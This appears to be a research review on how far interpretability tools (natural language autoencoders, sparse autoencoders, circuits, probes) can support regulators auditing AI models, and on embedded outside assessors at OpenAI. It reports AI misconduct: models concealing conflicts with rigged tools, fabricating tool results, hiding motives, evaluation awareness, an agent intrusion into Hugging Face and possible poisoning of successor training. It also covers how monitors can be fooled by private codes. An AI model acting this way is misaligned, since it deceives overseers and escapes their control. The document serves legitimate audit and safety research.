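Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

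*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*V*(*h*)) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns, through reinforcement, to write descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

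where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6–0.8.

The formula for *L* does not require the text to be readable or true. The text stays readable mainly because of how training begins. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes a guess about what a language model would be attending to at the end of each, and both halves of the NLA first learn from these guesses. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from their style.

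Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why a good reconstruction is weak evidence of truth. They imagine a two-part description of an activation. The first part is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. A false explanation with similar wording could therefore score as well as the true one.

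True information can also go unrewarded, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show with a small example. NLA training scales every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The lowest error the reconstructor can expect is

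2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the directions that the text leaves possible. With all four possible, *μ* is zero and the error is 2. A true statement that the activation is horizontal rules out up and down. But left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by including the statement.

### What Anthropic found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support the method with several cases that they checked in other ways. In the most convincing one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text indicated that the model was treating the user as probably a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English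 but left the responses in the original language.

The researchers also tested whether NLAs can detect that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't write this down. Since nobody can observe the suspicion directly, they changed conditions that should raise or lower it. The NLA readings of suspicion mostly changed as expected. They were more frequent on tests than in ordinary use, rose and fell when researchers steered the model towards or away from thoughts of testing, and tended to fall when Claude rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. On 10 of 16 tests, the NLA flagged suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those 10 tests, the model never mentioned being tested.

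Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments detect some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that the difference must be the model's belief. An activation that represented artificial-looking prompts would respond in much the same way. This is a fair objection, but a developer that wants more realistic tests could still use the readings to compare prompts.

The readings can also miss suspicions of being tested that the model has put in writing. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple check of what the model had written. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but the NLA's text did not reveal the written suspicion even for tokens right beside it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being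 tested.

They also report that the NLA makes false claims. For example, it wrongly claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstructions.

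All these error checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, because a grader can look those up. They don't give an error rate for claims about what the model intends, which matter most in a safety report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues back up such claims with other methods in their case studies. But Šekrst and Geld point out that there may be no independent way to check a claim about a hidden objective in a commercial model.

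### What outsiders found

Outsiders tested NLAs using the training code and open-model versions that Anthropic released, but Anthropic did not release the code for its own evaluations.

Lek and colleagues checked four of the released NLAs, using language models as judges. For each NLA, at least 76% of the claims in its text were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. One passage said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the man's real name, but the NLA gave three different invented names. A judge that saw only the NLA's text could still pick the passage's continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

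The 76% figure may overstate the tool's errors. A claim counted as unsupported if it did not follow from the passage, so a correct statement about the model's unwritten plans could count against the tool. But many of the errors were plain inventions, like the names above. Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs of their own with Anthropic's method and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found no such rise on its Claude models, but no drop in false claims either.

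A different test measures whether the reconstructor depends on individual claims at all. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from the text of a released NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative and measured the drop in reconstruction quality:

Δ = quality with the original claim − quality with the changed claim

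If a claim matters to the reconstruction, Δ should be clearly above zero. Δ was clearly above zero for only about 2% of the claims, although the NLA reconstructed activations well overall. The score seems to depend mostly on the gist of the text. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor could pick out the true description of an activation from a set that included false ones. The false descriptions came from other conversations or were copies of the true one with a few details changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human reviewer, because it had trained with the verbalizer and could compare each description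 with the real activation.

The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies with false details, it won only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. When only one claim was changed, it won 60% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%, which includes chance). Lightly rewording a true description increased the reconstructor's error by 1.78 degrees on average, while making one claim false increased it by 0.06 degrees.

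Denamganaï's line-up treats the NLA's original text as true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" swaps one false claim for another, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to work better with the original. Some of the near-chance result may come from such pairs. The samples were also small, at 35 to 40 conversations per comparison. A better test would use only claims that a person had first checked against the conversation.

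The verbalizer and reconstructor in an NLA could also develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "blue" whenever the passage said "red", and the reconstructor might learn to translate it back. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the text was false. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs in a small artificial setting where the correct content was known exactly. A separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the code, made much less use of the false wording.

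The larger NLAs show little sign of codes like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text of their Claude NLAs and translated it into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found a similarly small effect in the released Qwen NLA when another model reworded its text. But an auditor should repeat these checks for each new NLA, because further training could produce a code that an earlier version lacked.

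The text may also contain information that did not come from the activation. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* finds that popular methods for turning activations into text can succeed on earlier benchmarks without any access to the internals of the model they are supposed to describe. An auditor can learn the topic of a conversation from the transcript, so an NLA that correctly reports the topic adds no information. A useful test needs a question that can't be answered from the transcript alone, or at least a comparison with a good reader who has only the transcript.

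### Attempts to make the text more reliable

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests closer to what auditors need. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani did the work in its fellowship programme, so these are not outside tests, but the two researchers released their code. They trained NLAs on another small open model, Qwen3-8B.

In one test, Qwen had to infer the native language of an essay's author or when a book was written. It was usually more accurate reading an NLA's description of its own activations than reading the original text. The NLA had revealed information in those activations that Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the original text alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model might therefore learn more from the transcript than from the NLA.

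In another test, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions sometimes called the result fake. When Qwen had made nothing up, only about 1% of descriptions did so. A regulator would want this kind of error rate. But the share of fabrications detected varied greatly between NLAs trained in the same way from different random starting points, so a developer that retrains its NLA would need to test it again.

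Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, some scores, including the one for identifying a book's period, fell even as the reconstructions improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. A developer that chose its NLA by reconstruction score could end up with a worse auditing tool.

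They also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that a judge could verify. When they did this throughout training, its output contained fewer false claims but became vague. Doing it only briefly at the end of training made claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that researchers had injected into the activations. The judge could check claims about the input text and its likely continuation, but not about the model's intentions, so nobody knows whether claims about intentions also became more accurate.

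Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and must remove the noise. In the four-direction example, a noisy copy might leave "right" and "up" as the likely answers, so stating that the activation is horizontal becomes useful. In three open models, this change kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, although it still does not reward truth directly.

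Dingeto argues for changing how the model under study is trained. Extra components used during training encourage the model to store chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read, and an auditor can then check the NLA's claims against the probe. In a test on a small model, Dingeto edited false descriptions to maximize their reconstruction score. The probe still separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. Without the special training, a probe scored 0.51. The method only works for information chosen in advance, and the developer has to train the model differently, so it would not help much with an unexpected motive in an existing model.

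### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs have done poorly in most of these comparisons. In the 2026 version of the hidden-motive game, the SAE trained on general data did not reliably help. It found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the SAEs Goodfire had released for Llama gave little benefit over chat for any type of model. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit over reading the transcript.

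One exception was an AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight of 16. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

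SAEs still have advantages over tools that write text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an SAE performs a simple calculation on the activation, which presumably makes its output less likely to contain invented details. Running an SAE also takes much less compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical, let alone on a whole training run. A developer that wants to monitor millions of transcripts may have to use SAEs or probes to decide which ones to examine more closely.

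SAE features can also help check an NLA's account. In one Anthropic test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then used SAE features to estimate what had influenced the reply. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had more estimated influence than one for the calculator's result, and it was already active while the model read the question.

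An auditor who receives an SAE finding can ask for two inexpensive comparisons. The first compares the SAE with a probe trained to detect the same property, if labelled examples exist. If the probe is more accurate, the developer should explain why it relied on the SAE. The second compares the SAE with one trained on a copy of the model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. If people find equally convincing labels for the second SAE's features, the first SAE's labels are weak evidence of what the real model has learned.

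## How much weight can a single finding bear?

Auditing games measure how often a tool is right across many models. A regulator usually has to judge one finding about one model, with no known answer to check it against. How much weight that finding deserves depends mainly on two things that researchers can measure but rarely do: whether another competent analyst would have reached it, and how often the tool is wrong when the truth is known.

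### Whether a second analyst would agree

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a finding depends on the analyst's choices. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary".

To find the circuit behind this behaviour, software runs the model on a normal sentence and on an altered one. For each of the 32,491 connections between the model's components, it estimates how much the answer would change if that connection carried the signal from the altered sentence. It keeps the connections that matter most. The analyst has to decide how to alter the sentence, what to put in place of the original signal, how to score the answer and how good a circuit has to be, among other things.

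Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published software and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. This gave 15,840 usable combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the selection rule, which left 7,561.

A short program turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file under Annex IV, the EU AI Act's list of technical documentation. The statement gave the part of the model that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the chance that two combinations picked at random give different statements:

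*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of combinations and *n*ᵢ is the number that gave statement *i*. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five reach one conclusion, three a second and two a third. They form 45 pairs, of which 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

In Mahale's study the figure was 73.2%. The most common statement, found in 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, found in 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. A regulator could have received either statement from a competent analyst using the same software on the same model.

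Mahale proposes a simple filing criterion. A company may file a statement if

share of combinations that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement needs a share of at least 80%. The GPT-2 statements failed at this level and at the stricter levels of 10% and 5%. Even a simplified version for members of the public, with only two possible statements, reached just 72.9%.

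Standardising any one setting left the flip rate high. Fixing the metric used to score the answer helped most, reducing the rate to 59.4%, while fixing any one of the others left it above 70%. Mahale also removed circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, but 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers mattered.

That average combines different results for large and small circuits. When the statement kept its size term, circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same statement, while smaller circuits of equal size disagreed in 34–58% of pairs. However, the large circuits include so much of the model that they explain little.

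Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of matching sizes. Among circuits of the same size, random ones disagreed in 42.3% of pairs and discovered ones in 27.5%. The software therefore finds real structure in the model, though not reliably enough for a company to file the result of a single run. Across all sizes together, the random circuits looked slightly more consistent, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but this is misleading because a large random circuit touches every component of the model and so always yields the same statement.

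The study covers one small model and one task. Of the four metrics, a single one accounted for over half of the surviving combinations, because the selection rule rejected most of the others. Mahale has planned a smaller replication on a second model, Pythia-160m. The study's statements also differ from the white-box findings in system cards, which mostly concern what a model represents at a particular moment, so the 73.2% figure doesn't apply to those findings.

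The filing criterion is easier to carry over, but a developer could game it. The developer decides which settings count as defensible, so it could declare a narrow range. It could also file something vague, such as "several layers contribute to this behaviour", which nearly every combination of settings would support. If all the settings share a flaw, the statement will be stable but wrong. The criterion works best as a minimum requirement. With a closed tool, overseers also have to take the developer's word that the criterion is met, since nobody else can run the other combinations.

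### Different circuits, same computation

The best objection to Mahale's conclusion is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears, A B C appears again later, and the model has to predict D. They changed only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits.

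The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens generally helped with common ones too, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the software picks one of many equivalent circuits, partly by chance.

Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed on whether they got an example right or wrong 60% of the time, which is almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.)

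This reply is only partly convincing. The smallest circuits were right on about half of the examples, so they barely reproduced the behaviour they were supposed to explain, and their disagreement is weak evidence about the mechanism in the full model. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed with each other on 92% of examples. However, even if Makou and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the regulator still has a problem, because it receives only the statement, and "early layers" and "late layers" are contradictory answers to the same question.

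Nor is the instability confined to GPT-2. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also tested two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. For each of three tasks, they drew 100 random resamples of the examples, extracted a circuit from each, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits:

*J* = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

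The average overlap under resampling was 0.56 across models and tasks, and the Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar weakness. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across SAEs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But as a group, the unstable features cover directions that recur across SAEs.

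An auditor who is shown a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" can ask whether a second SAE, trained from a different starting point, has a matching feature. If it doesn't, the feature may be an accident of how the first SAE was trained.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an explanation can be stable at the level of the overall computation while the individual components change, so researchers should treat their choice of level as a hypothesis and test it. For a regulator, the claim that a model copies the earlier token might therefore deserve real weight even when the claim that twelve particular components do the copying deserves almost none.

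Researchers have also tried to make circuits themselves more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees a circuit's structure will stay the same when the set of examples changes within fixed limits. The guarantee covers only changes to the data, so it would not settle disagreements that come from the analyst's other choices.

### What an auditor could check

Peer review does not reliably catch these problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

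Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and gradually turn them into auditing guidelines. They list many checks that an auditor could already run, including these:

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The tool finds convincing patterns in anything | Run it on a model with random weights or on scrambled labels |
| The published examples are unusually favourable | Run it on a random sample and report the failures |
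| The information is present but the model doesn't use it | Change the information and see whether the behaviour changes |
| A feature is an accident of training | Train several SAEs and see whether it recurs |
| The result depends on one metric or prompt format | Repeat the analysis with others |

They also describe an invented audit of a hospital model that reads short patient descriptions and labels some as urgent. Researchers claim to have found the components that do the medical reasoning. The auditors collect the code, the exact model version and the random seeds, read a sample of the prompts, and reproduce the main results on new ones. They find a problem only when they examine the metric.

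The researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose a component raises that probability from 30% to 40%, but also raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 15% to 20%. "Urgent" is twice as likely as "non-urgent" before and after, so the component has not affected the choice between them. When the auditors compare the two labels directly, they find that several supposedly important components have almost no effect, and they reject the central claim.

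The result in this example is perfectly repeatable but wrong, so an auditor who stopped after reproducing it would have approved the study. This is why Lan and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality. Most of their checks require the code, the settings and permission to run new cases. If a developer refuses to share these even in confidence, the audit can't get past its second step.

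### From error rates to weight

Suppose a tool gives the same answer every time. Its weight as evidence then depends on how often that answer is wrong. Let *F* mean that a model has a certain fault, *S* that it is sound, and *E* the result the tool gave. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possibility after the result:

P(*F* | *E*) = P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*) / P(*E*)

P(*S* | *E*) = P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*) / P(*E*)

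Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*E*):

P(*F* | *E*) / P(*S* | *E*) = [P(*F*) / P(*S*)] × [P(*E* | *F*) / P(*E* | *S*)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds describe what the regulator believed before seeing the result, and the likelihood ratio is the weight of the result. *An Investigation into Compound Likelihood Ratios for Forensic DNA Mixtures* gives the same rule for DNA evidence. According to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, the vast majority of experts in forensic statistics consider this the logically correct way to evaluate evidence.

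Here is an invented example. A detector catches 90% of models that have a certain fault and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Before the test, the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the fault, which is odds of 1 to 9. The detector finds nothing. A faulty model gives a clean result 10% of the time and a sound one 99% of the time, so

likelihood ratio = 0.10 / 0.99 ≈ 0.101

posterior odds = (1/9) × 0.101 ≈ 0.0112

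This is a probability of about 1.1%. If the detector had flagged the model instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.90/0.01 = 90, and the probability of a fault would have risen to about 91%.

The weight of a clean result depends mostly on how often the tool misses faults, while a flag's weight depends mostly on how often the tool flags sound models. If a developer publishes only one of these error rates, the regulator can judge the weight of only one kind of result.

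Statisticians disagree about whether a decision-maker should use a likelihood ratio calculated by an expert. Lund and Iyer argued that the theory behind likelihood ratios covers personal decisions and does not justify passing a ratio from an expert to a separate decision-maker. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) criticised that view in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. A regulator can avoid much of the dispute by asking the developer for the raw test counts and calculating the ratio itself.

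### When the tool may not work on this model

The calculation above assumes that the detector performs as well on the regulator's model as it did in tests. With interpretability tools this is often the weakest assumption. Researchers usually test a tool on planted faults in small open models, and the developer then uses it to look for natural faults in a large closed one.

To include this doubt, suppose there is a 30% chance that the tool is uninformative on this model, meaning that it flags 1% of all models whether or not they have the fault. A faulty model now gives a clean result with probability

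0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.367

A sound model gives a clean result 99% of the time. If a faulty model gives one 36.7% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.367/0.99 ≈ 0.37, and a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4%. If a faulty model gave one only 10% of the time, the chance of a fault would fall to 1.1%.

A more accurate detector would barely help. If *u* is the chance that the tool is uninformative, and the rate of false alarms is the same either way, then

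likelihood ratio of a clean result = *u* + (1 − *u*) × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

The second term cannot be negative, so the ratio cannot fall below *u*. With a 30% doubt, even a detector that missed nothing in its tests could only reduce the risk from 10% to 3.2%. But if the developer kept the 90% detector and used better validation to cut the doubt to 5%, a clean result would reduce the risk to 1.6%. A regulator should therefore care much more about tests on the model in question than about a better score on someone else's benchmark.

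The same doubt usually does less harm to a flag, though this depends on how the tool fails:

| | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The tool certainly works on this model | 1.1% | 91% |
| 30% chance that it is uninformative and flags 1% of all models | 4.0% | 88% |
| 30% chance that it is uninformative and flags 20% of all models | 3.6% | 53% |

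A tool that fails silently mostly damages clean results. One that fails by flagging everything in sight also damages flags.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a similar argument about estimates of catastrophic risk. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

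Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues note that an extra uncertainty could in principle raise or lower an estimate, but an estimate that is already extremely low can change much only by rising.

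Enormous likelihood ratios have the same limit. TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 170 quintillion for the shirt collar in the Wakefield case. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, for instance because somebody switched samples, a reported match can't support a likelihood ratio above about 10,000.

Repeating the test does little to remove this kind of doubt. Two clean results from the invented detector would seem to reduce the risk to about 0.1% if its errors were independent from run to run. With the 30% doubt, the risk stays at 3.3%, because a tool that is uninformative on this model will be uninformative both times. A clean result from a second tool that has the same error rates but fails independently of the first would reduce the risk to 1.5%. Independent tools are hard to find, since a probe and an SAE may read the same layer or depend on the same labelled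 examples.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare repeated measurement with other ways to strengthen evidence from a possibly unreliable instrument: testing other consequences of the hypothesis, finding theoretical support for the instrument, and calibrating it. For an interpretability tool, calibration could mean planting a fault in a copy of the model under review and checking whether the tool finds it. If it does, the regulator has a reason to lower *u*, though a weaker reason if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

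### How many known cases are enough

Developers have to estimate error rates from a limited number of cases, so a perfect score can mean very little. If a tool's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* faulty models is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is the one where

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

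A tool that catches all 30 faults in a test could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%, according to the statistical rule of three, which gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. A cautious regulator would therefore treat it much like a tool that catches 90% of faults. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 faulty models without a miss.

Imperfect scores also have wide margins of error. A tool that catches 27 of 30 faults has an observed miss rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If the true miss rate were 27%, a clean result would reduce the risk in the invented example only to 2.9%, even if we were certain the tool works on the model.

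Drug regulators already use the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when none of the *n* patients in a trial has a certain side effect, regulators require the company to assume that its rate could be as high as 3/*n*. The rule also applies to subgroups. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, its overall rate could be as high as one in 1,000. If only 300 of those patients were elderly, the rate among the elderly could be as high as one in 100.

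An interpretability tool needs to be tested separately on each type of fault. Testing it on thirty models that flatter their users gives little evidence of whether it can detect sabotage. The test cases also have to be reasonably independent, and AuditBench's 56 models share only 14 hidden behaviours. If each behaviour counts as one case, a tool that found all 14 could still miss about 19% of new behaviours.

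### Published error rates

Few published results include everything this calculation needs, but some are complete enough to give a rough answer.

In Anthropic's repeat of its hidden-motive game, an AI agent with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of audits. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, an audit that found nothing would multiply the odds of a hidden motive by at least 0.85, lowering a prior risk of 10% to about 9%. The audit may still be worth running because it sometimes finds a hidden motive.

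With the best tool on AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 58% of runs. If a model had a 10% risk of being unsound and the agent raised no false alarms, a clean result would reduce that risk to 4.5%. A flag is harder to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If the agent flagged sound models 1% of the time, a flag would raise the risk from 10% to 87%. If it flagged them 10% of the time, a flag would raise the risk to 39%. That difference would probably change the decision about whether to release the model.

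The probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and flagged 1% of honest ones. These per-response rates are excellent, but deceptive responses may be rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 responses the probes would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flags would be correct, so someone would have to check them before concluding that the model had been deceptive.

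These rates also don't measure how often the probe would clear a model with a hidden objective. Such a model might be honest in every response the auditor samples, and the probe would then correctly report no deception.

Regulators often can't calculate how much weight a vendor's claim should carry. Without error rates for the health check in Goodfire's Silico, for example, a regulator can't calculate how much a clean result should count. A flag from the same tool can still be useful because it shows the auditor where to look, and a transcript or an experiment may then confirm the problem. A clean result gives the auditor nothing to follow up, so its weight depends entirely on the tool's record.

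## Does it matter who makes the tool and who pays for it?

When outsiders cannot run a tool, they can learn how well it has performed only from the people who make it, use it or get permission to test it. Many of these people have a financial interest in the results. In November 2026, OpenAI appointed four outside organisations as "embedded assessors", which work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. One of them, Goodfire, will use its own platform. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI had explored buying it.

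These ties don't show that Goodfire's findings will be wrong. But studies of pollution audits and medical trials have found that results tend to favor whoever pays for them. One large experiment tested a way to prevent this.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The programme followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too.

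Apollo Research explained later that month why access during development matters. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier. A misaligned model might also do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to poison its successor's training.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors on 16 November:

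| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published along the way |
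| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; public findings on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish which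 requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo's terms are similar. According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

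These terms would let an assessor publish unfavorable findings, but perhaps not the evidence for them. This is a particular problem for interpretability because the evidence for a white-box finding is mostly activations, features and internal transcripts, all of which a developer could reasonably call confidential. An assessor might report that a probe found signs of deception in 3% of transcripts but have to leave out everything a reader would need to check the claim.

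Limiting Transluce's public findings to released models could also hide the most useful results. Anthropic's readings of the cover-ups by Mythos Preview, for example, came from earlier versions of the model. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a similar finding about an internal-only model would reach the safety committee but not the public.

Companies can also restrict when assessors publish. OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors, released in September, include giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to defend if the finding is that a model already in use deceives people.

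### Goodfire's interests

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke several times in the summer of 2026 with Goodfire, which it describes as backed by Anthropic. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A second Information article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's account of the first report, Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

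Goodfire's assignment also differs from the others because its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find faults and make safety improvements. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is happy that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. OpenAI mentions no fee in the description of the role that he quotes.

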